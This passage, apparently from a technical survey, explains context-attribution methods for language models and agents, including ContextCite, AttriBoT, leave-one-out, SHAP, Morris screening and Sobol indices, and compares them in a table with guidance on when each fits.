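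The other two pairwise interactions were also clearly organised by the gaps between their months, but removing them made almost no difference. Later in the network, keeping only the mean and hABC gave better accuracy than leaving the activation unchanged. A component of the activation can therefore have a clear structure and account for some of the variance without contributing to the answer. Sobol indices for an output score avoid this problem because they count only variation that reaches the output. The activation method is also limited to a few variables, since a fourth month would raise the number of prompts per wording to 20,736.

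### Context attribution for language models

Context attribution methods estimate which parts of a long prompt led a language model to write a particular response. The usual score is the probability the model assigns to its original response, so the analyst needs access to the model's token probabilities.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes each sentence of the context with probability one half, records the log-odds of the original response, and repeats this 32 to 256 times. It then fits a weighted sum with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. Using fewer runs than sentences can work only if few sentences matter, which screening also assumes. Apart from LASSO's shrinkage, the weights are Banzhaf values of the log-odds.

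How well the weights predict the effects of random deletions also shows roughly how much sentences interact. In Trinh and colleagues' tests with a Llama model, the rank correlation was 0.97 for TyDi QA, where the context is a Wikipedia article, and 0.87 for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Squaring these figures suggests that the sentences' separate effects explain about 94% and 76% of the variance. These percentages only approximate the first-order shares, because they come from rank correlations and the weights have some estimation error.

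Leave-one-out for language models usually compares log-probabilities, as the score in *CausalArmor* does. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces the computation this takes in several ways. Reusing the stored computation for the text before each deletion saves about half. Scoring whole paragraphs first, and then only the sentences in the highest-scoring paragraphs, saves more. A smaller model from the same family can also estimate the scores, since it only has to compute the probability of the larger model's response, not generate one. Together these steps made the calculation up to 300 times faster for models with about 70 billion parameters.

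Scoring paragraphs first assumes that a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. The method would fail if two paragraphs stated the same fact. Removing either one alone would change nothing, so the method could discard both.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of model evaluations needn't grow with the length of the prompt. Their algorithm estimates all the leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε, using a number of evaluations proportional to

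√(log(1/ε)) / ε

Halving the error therefore takes slightly more than twice as many evaluations, whereas ordinary random sampling needs four times as many. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires the model to be "stable", which roughly means that complicated interactions between tokens are weak. It also requires gradients, so it isn't available for models that users can reach only through a provider's interface. They tested the algorithm on a model with one billion parameters.

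*TokenShapley* (2025) assigns Shapley values to single words or word fragments. It compares the model's internal representations of the context and the response, so it doesn't need a new run for every subset.

### Text that the model already knows

A document can repeat what the model learned in training as well as what another document states. To study this, Trinh and colleagues trained models on cybersecurity texts, then asked them questions with six passages in the context, three from the training texts and three from texts the models had not seen. Three removal-based methods, ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, generally gave the passages lower scores after training. Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess whether each passage came from the training texts. The best of the four methods they tested was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

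They regard the lower scores as unfaithful because a passage supports the answer just as well when the model already knows it. But a removal score measures whether the answer depends on the passage, and that dependence falls when the model can answer without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the two, calling attribution "contributive" if it finds the sources that caused a statement and "corroborative" if it finds those that support it.

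Sobol indices don't solve the problem. In the example with the score max(U, T), let U be the document and T the model's own knowledge. That knowledge is present in every run, so the score is always 1 and removing the document never changes it. The model may still have taken its answer from the document. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal state where an answer came from. When the context and the model's memory were each sufficient to answer, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. A better test is to replace the document with one that states something else, as in the earlier experiments with doctored search results.

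The result also depends on whether the rest of the response stays fixed. ContextCite scores a sentence given the sentences the model wrote before it, so it misses any influence a document had through those earlier sentences. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead traces influence from the prompt through each piece of generated text to the final answer. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that an attribution score has no clear meaning until the analyst states what is fixed. Analysts face a similar choice with agents, where they can test a frozen step or rerun the whole agent.

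### Which method suits which question

| Method | Sign | Interactions | One case or many | Two interchangeable channels | Runs for d channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | Yes | Only those at the full input, not shown separately | One | Both zero | d + 1 |
| LIME | Yes | Averaged into each weight | One | Equal weights, near zero if σ is small | Often thousands |
| RISE | Only relative to the mean | Averaged into each score | One | Both above the mean | 4,000 to 8,000 |
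| SHAP | Yes | Split among the channels | One | Half the credit each | 2^d, or m(d − 1) + 2 |
| ContextCite | Yes | Averaged into each weight | One | Equal weights | 32 to 256 |
| Morris | Yes, from μ | Shown by σ | Either | Both μ and σ above zero | r(d + 1) |
| Sobol | No | Separate shares | Either | Both total indices high | 2^d, or N(d + 2) |

The methods also respond differently to randomness in the output. Leave-one-out, SHAP and Banzhaf values average signed differences, so noise makes them less precise but doesn't bias them. Total Sobol indices average squared differences, which noise inflates, so they need the corrections described earlier.

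Leave-one-out is a reasonable first step for finding out why an agent took one particular action, because it needs few runs and describes the input the agent actually received. If several channels score zero, the analyst should also remove channels in pairs. Eight channels form 28 pairs, so both steps together take 37 runs, including one with nothing removed. Removing pairs won't reveal the agent's reliance on a fact that appears in three channels, but running all 256 combinations will, and the analyst can then compute every measure in the table from the same scores.

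SHAP is better when the credits must add up to the change in the output, for example to divide a loan decision among the documents it was based on. For a prompt with hundreds of sentences, ContextCite can find the few that matter most. Deleting those sentences together is a useful check on the result.

Averaging explanations of single cases can understate an input's effect across a population, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Morris screening can narrow 40 documents and tool results to a handful, and Sobol indices can then measure how much of the variation in the output across users' requests comes from each one and how much from their combinations. To test whether untrusted text can change an agent's actions at all, the analyst should replace it with text that calls for a different action and count how often the action changes.
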